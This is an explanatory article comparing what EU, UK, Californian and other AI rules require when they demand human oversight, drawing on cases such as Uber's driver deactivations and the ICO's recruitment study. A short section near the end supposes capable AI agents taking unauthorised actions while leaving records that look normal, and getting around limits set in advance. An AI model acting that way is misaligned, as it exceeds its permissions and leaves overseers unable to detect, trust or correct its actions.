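# What different AI regulations actually require when they demand human oversight

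## What a duty of human oversight is made of

In AI regulation, human oversight means any arrangement in which people supervise an AI system and can change what it does or what follows from its output. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies demand it in hiring, lending, policing, medicine and other fields where a wrong output can hurt someone. Their requirements differ, even though they describe oversight in much the same words.

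Two provisions of European Union law show how much oversight duties can differ. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use; the European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current wording. High-risk systems are those subject to the Act's strictest product duties, such as systems used in hiring or credit scoring.

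Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system. Article 22 concerns whether a person played any real part in refusing an individual applicant, while Article 14 concerns whether an employee could understand, override and stop the system itself. The bank could buy a system that fully meets Article 14 and then let it reject applicants without anyone reviewing its decisions. Or a clerk could carefully reconsider every refusal from a badly built system, which would satisfy Article 22 but would not fix the system's defects.

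### Four questions

Four questions help compare duties like these: who oversees, with what authority, with what information, and in how much time. The questions draw heavily on Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024). *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* holds that an overseer is effective if and only if they have the power to affect the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A statute can specify qualifications, powers, information and time, but it cannot command good intentions. Time is a separate question because a person with ten seconds per case cannot make real use of their qualifications, powers or information.

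The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes oversight arrangements that ought to work, and its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) collects cases in which oversight failed.

A weak requirement for who oversees a system specifies only "a human", while a strong one specifies people who are qualified in the field and trained on the system's limits and known failures, with more than one of them independently reviewing each high-stakes decision. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers used a tool that scores the risk of severe violence between partners. They reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the scores and sometimes followed them uncritically.

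Managers can undermine an operator's formal authority to override a system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS checklist guards against this by writing the power to override into the job description and giving operators "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal.

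An overseer who sees only the output has little to judge it by. Better arrangements also provide a plain-language explanation of the particular decision and a confidence score, which shows how certain the system is. But the EDPS warns that a coherent-looking explanation can make a flawed model seem more credible, and that explanations of routine cases reveal little about the unusual cases where a person is most needed.

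Time is the element that drafters most easily leave out. Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 specifies how much an overseer should have. The checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and "cool-down" periods for people who make demanding decisions. Social media moderators, by contrast, may have only seconds to assess a post that an automated system has flagged.

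Human oversight that looks adequate on paper can still fail in practice. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income welfare recipients reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had both the power and the understanding to override it. But management's targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

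### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The most common terms for oversight describe the person's role. A human is "in the loop" when nothing takes effect until a person acts, as when a caseworker must sign each refusal. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when an operator follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. A human "in command" decides when and how to use the system at all, and monitors its wider effects on society. The European Commission's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, written by an expert group, list all three as ways to ensure oversight.

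The group's definitions, which the reference page *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, are looser than this. They define "in the loop" as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, which the group thought neither possible nor desirable in many cases. This definition requires that a person be able to intervene, but it doesn't make their involvement a step the system cannot skip. An employee who could override any decision but never has to review one is arguably in the loop under the 2019 wording but on the loop in the ordinary sense.

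Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the loop metaphor with a test that asks what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision would be made, the person is constitutive, meaning necessary to the process, and they call this role a "gate". If the decision would be made anyway but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is corrective, a "switch". Their distinction falls between two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation. At one step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto. The two screens might look almost identical, but if the employee does nothing, the first process stops and the second continues.

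Corrective control also varies by timing. A person may set limits in advance, step in before an output takes effect, or review logs afterwards, which can change only later decisions. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a self-driving car that waits for the driver to confirm a lane change (a gate) but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (a switch). In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, so people can control the braking only through settings chosen beforehand, such as brake sensitivity.

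On their reading, the wording of Article 22 points to a gate, and Article 14 calls for a switch with someone ready to use it. They add that the switch may protect people better, since a person who clicks "approve" every time is a required step in the process but doesn't supervise it. That seems right. They also hold that true oversight is always corrective, but the current law doesn't fit that definition. Article 14 contains a gate, because two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 22 contains a switch, because a person whose contract or consent permits an automated decision can still ask for human intervention afterwards. The distinction works better for individual requirements than for whole laws.

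### Providers, deployers and automation bias

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider builds or commissions an AI system, then sells it or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer, such as an employer, bank or hospital, uses the system in its own work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, the provider must identify suitable oversight measures before the system goes on the market. Article 14 then lets the provider build those measures in, leave them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The split matters because only the deployer meets the job applicant, but it usually cannot redesign the software. The GDPR instead uses the term "controller" for the body that decides why and how to process personal data, which in these cases is often the deployer.

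Both have to deal with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The EDPS explains that the system has already weighed the data and narrowed the options before the person sees anything. The person may feel unqualified to contradict a specialised calculation, or may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. Time pressure makes the bias worse. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS argues that where people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person formally makes the decision. Article 14 names the bias but requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it, not that they resist it.

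### How binding each text is

A law is binding, and authorities and courts can enforce it, though sometimes only after a delay. Article 22 already applies, but Article 14 is law that does not yet apply. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives its start date as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

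Article 22 leaves open how much human involvement takes a decision outside its scope. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) filled this gap on behalf of Europe's data protection authorities. Under the guidelines, oversight of the decision must be more than "a token gesture", and the person needs the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. A court can disagree with the guidelines because they are the regulators' reading of the law, but companies can use them to see what a regulator is likely to argue.

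Harmonised standards are voluntary but have legal effect. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to turn a legal requirement into technical specifications, reviews the result, and may then cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it does, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a system that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law, as far as the standard covers the requirement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities then have to disprove compliance. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page calls such standards "decisive for legal certainty". The standard for human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is a draft, so following it does not yet create this presumption. It has clauses on reaction time, on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and on testing for automation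 bias. DIN, the German standards body, took public comments on it until 7 October 2026.

A voluntary framework has no legal effect of its own, although a customer may require it in a contract. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is one example. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions inconsistent with the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and has asked for a new standard. The EDPS checklist carries a disclaimer that it is not a formal compliance tool. So far, the texts with the most useful guidance on workload, reprisals and time for review are all voluntary.

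### What the overseer is for

People want a human involved for several reasons and tend to list them together, as In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* does with "human dignity, rights and safety". These reasons lead to different conclusions when the human makes the results worse. If the purpose is accuracy, reviewers who add more mistakes than they remove should be taken out of the process. Dignity, however, does not depend on the error rate. The legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* ties Article 22 to the idea that nobody should become "the mere object of a machine decision", and an official who makes mistakes but listens may serve that purpose when a more accurate algorithm would not.

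Accountability requires someone who can answer for the outcome and was able to affect it, so naming a responsible person is not enough. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight built around a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than those who had one. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an "illusion of human control", where people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

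Safety is closer to the stated aim of Article 14, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For physical dangers especially, speed and a safe way to halt the system matter more than careful deliberation. A review within a week may be fair to a rejected loan applicant, but it can't stop a car from hitting a pedestrian.

### A tool that errs and a model that misbehaves

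Most of these texts are based on the idea that a tool errs by giving a wrong output because of poor data, an unusual case or a design flaw. On this view, the error can be detected, and the difficulty is noticing it in time. The EDPS gives the examples of a Tesla on autopilot that failed in 2016 to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggested chemotherapy that did not suit the patients' conditions. Article 14 fits the same view, since overseers must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".

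A misbehaving model is a capable model that takes actions its operators did not authorise and may leave a record that looks normal. The worry applies most to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task through a series of actions with little human input in between. Article 14 does not exclude such cases, and an unauthorised action is surely unexpected performance. But overseers depend on information, and much of it may come from the system under suspicion, so they may see no reason to press the stop button.

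Gaube and colleagues list AI agents among the new challenges for oversight. Baum and Laux suspect that agents' speed, opacity and scale may make any oversight that reacts to what a system has done ineffective, but that limits people set in advance could still work. They have not yet fully developed this argument, and it holds only if the model cannot get around the limits.

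## The view that a person must take part in each decision

On this view, nobody should lose a loan, a job or an income because of a machine's output alone. France adopted a form of this idea in January 1978, when its data protection law barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, as Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). A 1995 EU directive turned the ban into a general right, which the GDPR kept as Article 22. The UK and California now have their own rules on automated decisions, but neither makes human involvement the default.

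### Why a person, and why beforehand

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing from the platform while they were locked out. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the company €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," said the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

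It matters that a person reviews the case before the account is suspended, because the driver may have missed a rent payment by the time an appeal reopens it. The driver also has to start the appeal. Regulators take even longer. *Automated decisions* (2026), an account of the case by the French data protection regulator CNIL, dates the drivers' collective complaint to 2020, six years before the fine. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber has appealed and that a spokesperson said its policies include human reviews. Part of the dispute may be about whether those reviews counted as human involvement.

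Appeals also help only people who know there is something to appeal. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that people often don't know that AI is being used in a way that affects them. If someone must consider every case before the decision takes effect, the protection doesn't depend on the affected person knowing that AI was used.

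A person can also consider facts that nobody built into the system. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft tool for organisations that design human review, gives several examples. Fraud software may flag an exceptionally high amount that a clerk would recognise as a misplaced comma. It may also misinterpret an empty address field when the applicant's address is protected. A monitoring system may rate a warehouse employee as underperforming for clocking in late on the day of a dentist appointment. Designers could write a rule for each of these cases, but they cannot foresee every unusual one.

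The Dutch authority concedes that people have biases an algorithm may not have, and that they struggle to weigh many factors at once. An algorithm is better suited to checking whether a job applicant has the minimum years of experience, while judging a cover letter generally takes a person. The argument for human involvement is therefore strongest where the outcome depends on individual circumstances and the loss is hard to reverse. It is much weaker for simple criteria, and it fails if the reviewer never really looks at the case.

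### Article 22, step by step

In the earlier example, a bank's credit-scoring system rejects applicants without anyone reviewing its decisions. Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit. "Similarly significant" is harder to define, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the bank's rejections qualify.

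If all three conditions hold, the bank may not decide this way unless an exception applies. The Article 29 Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition, and the EU's Court of Justice took the same view in December 2023. The article is worded as a right, which might suggest that the applicant has to object first. That would make a large difference to someone like an Uber driver, who may not know that software made the decision.

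A company may still automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When relying on a contract or consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A company can use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, in any of these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

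People need to know how a decision was made before they can contest it. The GDPR requires companies to disclose "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles they actually applied. The case concerned someone who had failed an automated credit check for a €10-a-month phone contract. According to Rijo, a company can no longer refuse to answer by citing trade secrets and must submit that claim to the competent authority or court.

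In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus. This proposal, which is separate from the AI amendments that postponed Article 14 of the AI Act, would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of situations in which companies may make them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. Rijo, writing in mid-October 2026, still sets out the original article as current law and mentions the Commission's change only as an attempt.

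### When the score is the decision

Lending often involves a credit bureau that calculates a score and a bank that uses it. The bureau could once deflect responsibility by arguing that it only supplied a number, and the bank by arguing that its own staff made the decision.

The Court of Justice closed this gap in the December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had turned someone down, and SCHUFA would explain the person's credit score only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would have to explain the score, and it did not understand how SCHUFA had calculated it.

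Under the judgment, placing an employee at the end of the process is less likely to satisfy Article 22. If the bank's clerk almost always follows the score, the bureau has in effect made the decision before the clerk opens the file. To change this, the clerk would need to have other grounds for deciding and use them. The bureau's own legal duties therefore depend on how much weight its customers' staff give to its scores. The same reasoning could probably apply to a company that sells candidate scores to employers.

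### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy.

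Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data. For other data, an organisation with a suitable legal basis may automate even significant decisions if it follows Article 22C, which requires it to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows ministers to specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, so a government could change the definition without passing a new Act.

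An employer in France can have software reject job applicants only under one of the three exceptions, while an employer in England needs no exception as long as it avoids sensitive data and applies the safeguards. The UK text therefore no longer reflects the view that a person must take part in each decision, though that view's central concept still determines who gets the safeguards.

The ICO's detailed interpretation of the rules is still a draft. The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) on 31 March, and the consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so no final version seems to have existed by then. Regulations taking effect on 12 May 2026 also require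 the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026). The ICO was still collecting evidence on AI agents for the code until 20 November, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

### The manager who glances at "red" candidates

Alongside the draft, the ICO published a study of automated recruitment based on its work with more than 30 employers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Most of these employers thought their tools only supported decisions, and required hiring managers to look at the tools' scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates by hand. The study's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* says the evidence indicated that the tools were making the decisions in practice.

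The ICO counts a person as taking part in a decision if they can really influence it before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. It does not count someone who applies the system's output without considering whether it was appropriate.

In the study's main example, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the rejections of red candidates are solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject them.

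This manager has formal authority, access to the relevant information and some training, but does not give the red candidates time or attention. An audit of job descriptions and software permissions would probably miss this, which is a problem for any definition of oversight that can be satisfied on paper.

The example also shows that human involvement can vary within a single recruitment round. A person fully considers the successful candidates but may not consider the rejected ones at all, even though they most need a reviewer. The ICO wants employers to apply meaningful human involvement to every candidate. It gives the contrasting example of a recruiter who reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, checks further material such as CVs, and then decides on each person.

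The ICO does not count the earlier work of managers and psychologists who chose what the tool should measure as human involvement in a decision, though some employers might. Its reason is that this work happens long before anyone applies and cannot change a particular outcome. This fits a rule about individual decisions, although good design may still do more for fairness than a tired manager reviewing the result at the end.

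The study's evidence on managers is suggestive. The ICO "frequently saw" signs that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring applicants, and employers could not consistently show how they guarded against this when they received many applications. The study also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

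### California's three conditions

California's rules cover "automated decisionmaking technology" that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Section 7001(e) of the regulations defines this as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

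California's test is the most exact in the three laws. Article 22 does not define human involvement, and the UK text adds the word "meaningful" but leaves the regulator to explain it. The manager in the ICO's example would probably fail California's second condition for the candidates marked red, since glancing at a colour is hardly analysing the output, let alone the candidate's answers.

Rijo reports that the duties apply from 1 January 2027. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans, will have to give notice beforehand, explain decisions on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. California does not ban solely automated decisions, so businesses there, as in the UK, do not need a human reviewer.

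The rules became narrower during drafting. The first proposal, in November 2024, also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which would have included many tools that only advise. The final version dropped this. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* also records that the agency removed wording on evaluating the need for human involvement from the rules on risk assessments. The final rules therefore define human involvement carefully but don't require risk assessments to consider whether a decision needs it.

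### What makes involvement meaningful

The Dutch tool goes into much more detail than the laws. The authority published it for consultation in March 2025 as non-binding guidance for organisations. It includes questions about whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, can correct its data, and could make the decision without it. It suggests using a team when one person cannot master both the subject and the software. Like the EDPS checklist, it warns against punishing reviewers who override the system. It also gives the example of a manager who sees that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never received instructions for changing it.

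Much of the tool deals with how a system shapes the reviewer's judgement. A red risk score can imply that someone has committed fraud before anyone has looked at the file, which makes the red, amber and green ratings in the ICO's example look like a poor choice. People also tend to hold on to whatever they see first, so the authority suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's results, then comparing their decisions with its results. It also suggests mixing randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm selected, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone in the pile belongs there.

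The Joint Committee makes a related demand in its September 2026 report. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee considers the mere presence of a human in the loop "not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement". It wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available.

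Independence in the committee's sense is a stricter standard than authority or competence. A clerk who sees the score before opening the file may be qualified and free to disagree, but still not be independent. A law that applied this standard would need rules about the order in which reviewers see information, and none of the three laws has any.

The committee's view remains a proposal. The committee also wants a dedicated AI law that would require organisations to say when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people and to explain what they use it for, as Rijo describes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). The government had two months to respond, and according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, that deadline passed with no commitments.

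The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that "improves the quality of the decisions". A diligent reviewer who makes decisions slightly worse would meet the ICO's and California's standards but not the EDPS's. Applying the EDPS standard therefore means measuring whether reviewers improve decisions.

The table applies the four questions to each text.

| Text | Who oversees | With what authority | With what information | In how much time |
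|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2017 guidelines | Someone competent to change the decision | To change the decision | All the relevant data | No minimum |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D, with the ICO's test | Someone competent to alter the decision | To alter it before it takes effect, with real discretion | Enough to judge whether the output was appropriate | No minimum |
| California, section 7001(e) | Someone who can interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | The output and any other relevant information | No minimum |
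| Joint Committee on Human Rights (proposal) | An informed and independent reviewer | Crick adds permission and practical power to act | Enough to reach an objective view | Crick adds enough time to act |
| Dutch Data Protection Authority (guidance) | Someone who understands both the decision and the algorithm, or a team | To overrule the algorithm without fear of punishment | Often more than the algorithm has, and the means to ask for more | Enough for the case, with no fixed figure |

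None of the three laws sets a minimum review time. The Dutch authority says there is "no ideal time unit" because the right amount depends on the context. It also says that less time makes a reviewer's involvement less meaningful, and it asks organisations how long reviewers take and whether they have a daily quota.

There are good reasons not to set a minimum review time. Five minutes is far too long to confirm that a document is missing and far too short to assess a disputed fraud allegation, and a reviewer can leave a file open until the time is up. But without a minimum, the time spent on each file depends on the workload. Suppose a hiring manager has two hours for 300 applications. If they spend five minutes on each of the 20 green candidates, they have about four seconds for each of the other 280. A witness before the Canadian Parliament described reviews of three to five seconds and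 called the practice "quasi-automation", according to testimony on openparliament.ca.

A more workable rule might require organisations to record how long reviews take and justify that time for each type of decision. A regulator could then compare the time spent on accepted and rejected applicants, which would have quickly exposed the ICO's manager.

### The incentive to add a reviewer

The main duties in all three laws apply to decisions made without human involvement, so an organisation can avoid those duties by adding a reviewer. The ICO tells employers they can either make human involvement meaningful for every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. Both options cost more than having a manager click "reject" 280 times and calling that human involvement. If nobody challenges this practice, the candidates get neither a person's consideration nor the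 right to contest the result.

Much therefore depends on the word "meaningful". In the EU, it can determine whether a decision is lawful, with the risk of fines on the scale of Uber's. In the UK and California, it determines whether a decision comes with extra rights. If regulators accept a token reviewer, organisations can avoid the rules with almost no effort. If regulators set the standard very high, many organisations may stop using reviewers, which UK and Californian law would generally allow but EU law would allow only under an exception.

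If an English recruiter carefully considers a candidate and rejects them, the candidate has no right under Article 22C to contest the decision, though discrimination law and the rest of data protection law still apply. The ICO says that meaningful involvement can be "its own safeguard". That is reasonable if the recruiter is good at the job, but even careful recruiters make mistakes. Colorado has adopted a right to human review after an adverse decision. Such a right would weaken the incentive to involve a person just to avoid safeguards if it also covered decisions that a person helped to make.

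## The view that a person must be able to watch and stop the system

Giving a person a real part in a decision takes it outside Article 22 of the GDPR but doesn't avoid the AI Act, because Article 14 applies to the system itself, whoever makes the final decision. This approach comes from product safety law, under which a manufacturer of industrial machinery must fit guards and usually an emergency stop before selling it, however careful the buyer's staff may be. By the same reasoning, nobody should sell an AI system that could seriously harm people unless someone can see what it is doing and stop it.

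### Why build oversight into the product

An overseer can use only the controls the system has. If a credit-scoring program shows only a number, training will not help a clerk find out which part of the applicant's history produced it. The clerk also cannot add a pause button to software that runs on a supplier's servers. The supplier can build in both an explanation of the score and a pause button, and it knows from its own testing where the system tends to fail. It also has to do this work only once, even if 200 banks buy the product.

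Product rules also cover systems that fall mostly outside Article 22. AI that controls traffic or a water supply makes thousands of small adjustments, and most of them are not decisions about a particular person. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives the example of a smart insulin pump in its guide to Article 14. A faulty sensor could distort the patient's blood readings and lead the system to propose a harmful dose. A right to contest the decision would be of little use to a patient who has already injected the insulin.

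A product is also easier to inspect than a person's attention. An authority would struggle to prove that a manager never really read an application, but it can find out in an afternoon whether the override function works, before anyone gets hurt. There is also an economic argument, which McClune (2026) sums up in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* by saying that oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after".

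The obvious weakness is that a company can buy a system with excellent controls and assign nobody to use them. A separate duty on deployers in Article 26 of the AI Act is meant to prevent this, so the approach depends heavily on how seriously deployers take that duty.

### What Article 14 asks of the designer

Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Even thorough checks before launch don't satisfy this. The paragraph also mentions "human-machine interface tools", so a control that exists only as a command for the developer's engineers would probably not meet the requirement.

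Paragraph 2 directs oversight especially at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. So if a hiring tool ranks women lower because of poor training data, the provider has to fix the data and can't simply tell recruiters to correct the rankings by hand.

Paragraph 2 also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Since the ICO's study of recruitment, a provider would struggle to claim that it could not foresee managers only glancing at candidates marked red. Arguably, the provider must now design the screen with that habit in mind, though no court has considered the point.

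Paragraph 3 requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't rank built-in measures above those left to the deployer. A provider could therefore try to build in very few measures and write in the manual that a qualified employee must check every output. The provider would have to show that this was appropriate, but the Act gives no test for that.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the wording that the European Commission publishes, they must be able to:

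- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

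Abilities (a) to (c) mostly concern information, and (d) and (e) concern authority, but none concerns how much time the overseer has. A provider could meet all five with a system that gives the overseer two seconds to react, unless a regulator decided that two seconds is too short for anyone to oversee a system "effectively".

The Act doesn't define "disregard", "override" or "reverse", but they seem to describe different functions. A recruiter might disregard a ranking by ignoring it, override it by moving a candidate up the list, and reverse it by reinstating someone the system has already rejected. Reversal is probably the hardest to build, because the system has to keep good enough records to find the people affected, and they may already have received rejection emails.

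Stopping a system can be dangerous too, which is why the Act calls for a safe state. An insulin pump that shut off completely could kill a diabetic patient, so its safe state might be a fixed dose that a doctor has chosen in advance. AESIA recommends that every system have an immediate off switch and a continuity plan so that the process it supported can recover, since a benefits office, for example, still has to pay people after it turns off its software.

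### Two people for each biometric match

Paragraph 5 is much stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. If a stadium lawfully uses cameras this way to look for banned supporters, the stadium, as the deployer, may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

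The extra check guards against false matches. A system that scans 50,000 faces will produce some even if it is very accurate, and each one could lead security staff to remove an innocent person. But "separately" is open to interpretation. If the second reviewer can see that the first has confirmed the match, they may just agree.

The exception applies to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate. A police force can't decide this for itself. Even so, the exception covers the settings where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation, while the stadium has to keep its two reviewers. Governments can argue that officers sometimes have to act within seconds, which is a good reason for an exception in emergencies, but this exception isn't limited to them.

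The exception removes only the second reviewer, and the rest of Article 14 still applies. Article 26 also prohibits police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recordings. So someone must still consider the match before an arrest, although that person may be working alone.

### The deployer has to supply the overseer

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Beyond these duties, deployers remain free to organise their own staff.

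Some managers in the Polish job centres discouraged overrides. Under Article 26, this would arguably deprive the overseer of authority, and the job centre would be in breach even if the software worked perfectly. "Support" could require even more. The Act doesn't explain the word, but a regulator might read it to include enough colleagues, technical help and protected time.

The competence requirement also means different things in different workplaces. AESIA recommends that a team with expertise in medical treatment, technical operation and risk oversee the insulin pump, because a doctor may recognise a wrong dose but be unable to tell that a sensor has failed. It also recommends testing people after their training to check that they understood it. A small employer with one HR manager will find this difficult, so it depends more on the quality of the provider's instructions.

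A provider or deployer in breach can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. If an overseer misses an error, the provider could blame the deployer for not training them, and the deployer could blame the provider for a misleading screen. Good records would help settle such disputes, and AESIA recommends logging both what the system proposed and what the person finally did.

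### The Act does not require a person to take every decision

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that grades exams or ranks job applicants may act by itself as long as a suitable person can watch it and step in. Only biometric matches have to wait for human confirmation. Companies and commentators often wrongly describe the Act as requiring a human in the loop for all high-risk decisions.

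The misreading is understandable because many of the same systems also come under Article 22 of the GDPR, which often does require human involvement, and because some official advice goes further than the Act. AESIA says a person usually needs to validate each action in high-risk uses, and usually recommends this even when there are many actions. It is less supportive of letting a system act when a person can only reverse the result afterwards, since some harm to people's rights is hard to undo. That advice may be wise for a benefits office, but it is not a legal requirement, and AESIA accepts that there are often too many actions to check each one.

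Overseeing only a system's aggregate results doesn't seem to be enough for Article 14 by itself, because overseers must be able to override an output "in any particular situation". In Principle gives the example of a system that decides employees' pay rises. Someone who oversees only its aggregate results would check that it maintained a certain level of parity, and would never look at an individual employee's case. This might be the best way to notice discrimination, which is almost invisible in a single decision.

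Others would hand part of the monitoring to software. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a 2026 discussion on the Commission's Futurium forum, one contributor argues that people may not have to perform every oversight activity themselves to comply with Article 14. Automated monitors could continuously check that oversight remains available and effective, at a scale manual review couldn't match. This fits the text if the monitor alerts a person who can then act. If the software also decides how to respond, it is hard to see how "natural persons" are still overseeing the system.

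### Adding a reviewer does not lower the risk category

In draft guidelines from May 2026 on how to classify systems, the Commission rejected the argument that a provider can avoid the high-risk rules if a person always makes the final decision. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the reasoning is that human involvement can't change the purpose or the area for which the provider intends the system, so it doesn't affect the classification. The provider does, however, need human involvement to comply with the high-risk rules.

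Under this reading, the recruitment tool in the ICO's study is high-risk even if a manager carefully reviews its ratings, because it still evaluates job candidates. An employer therefore gains nothing under the AI Act by adding a token reviewer.

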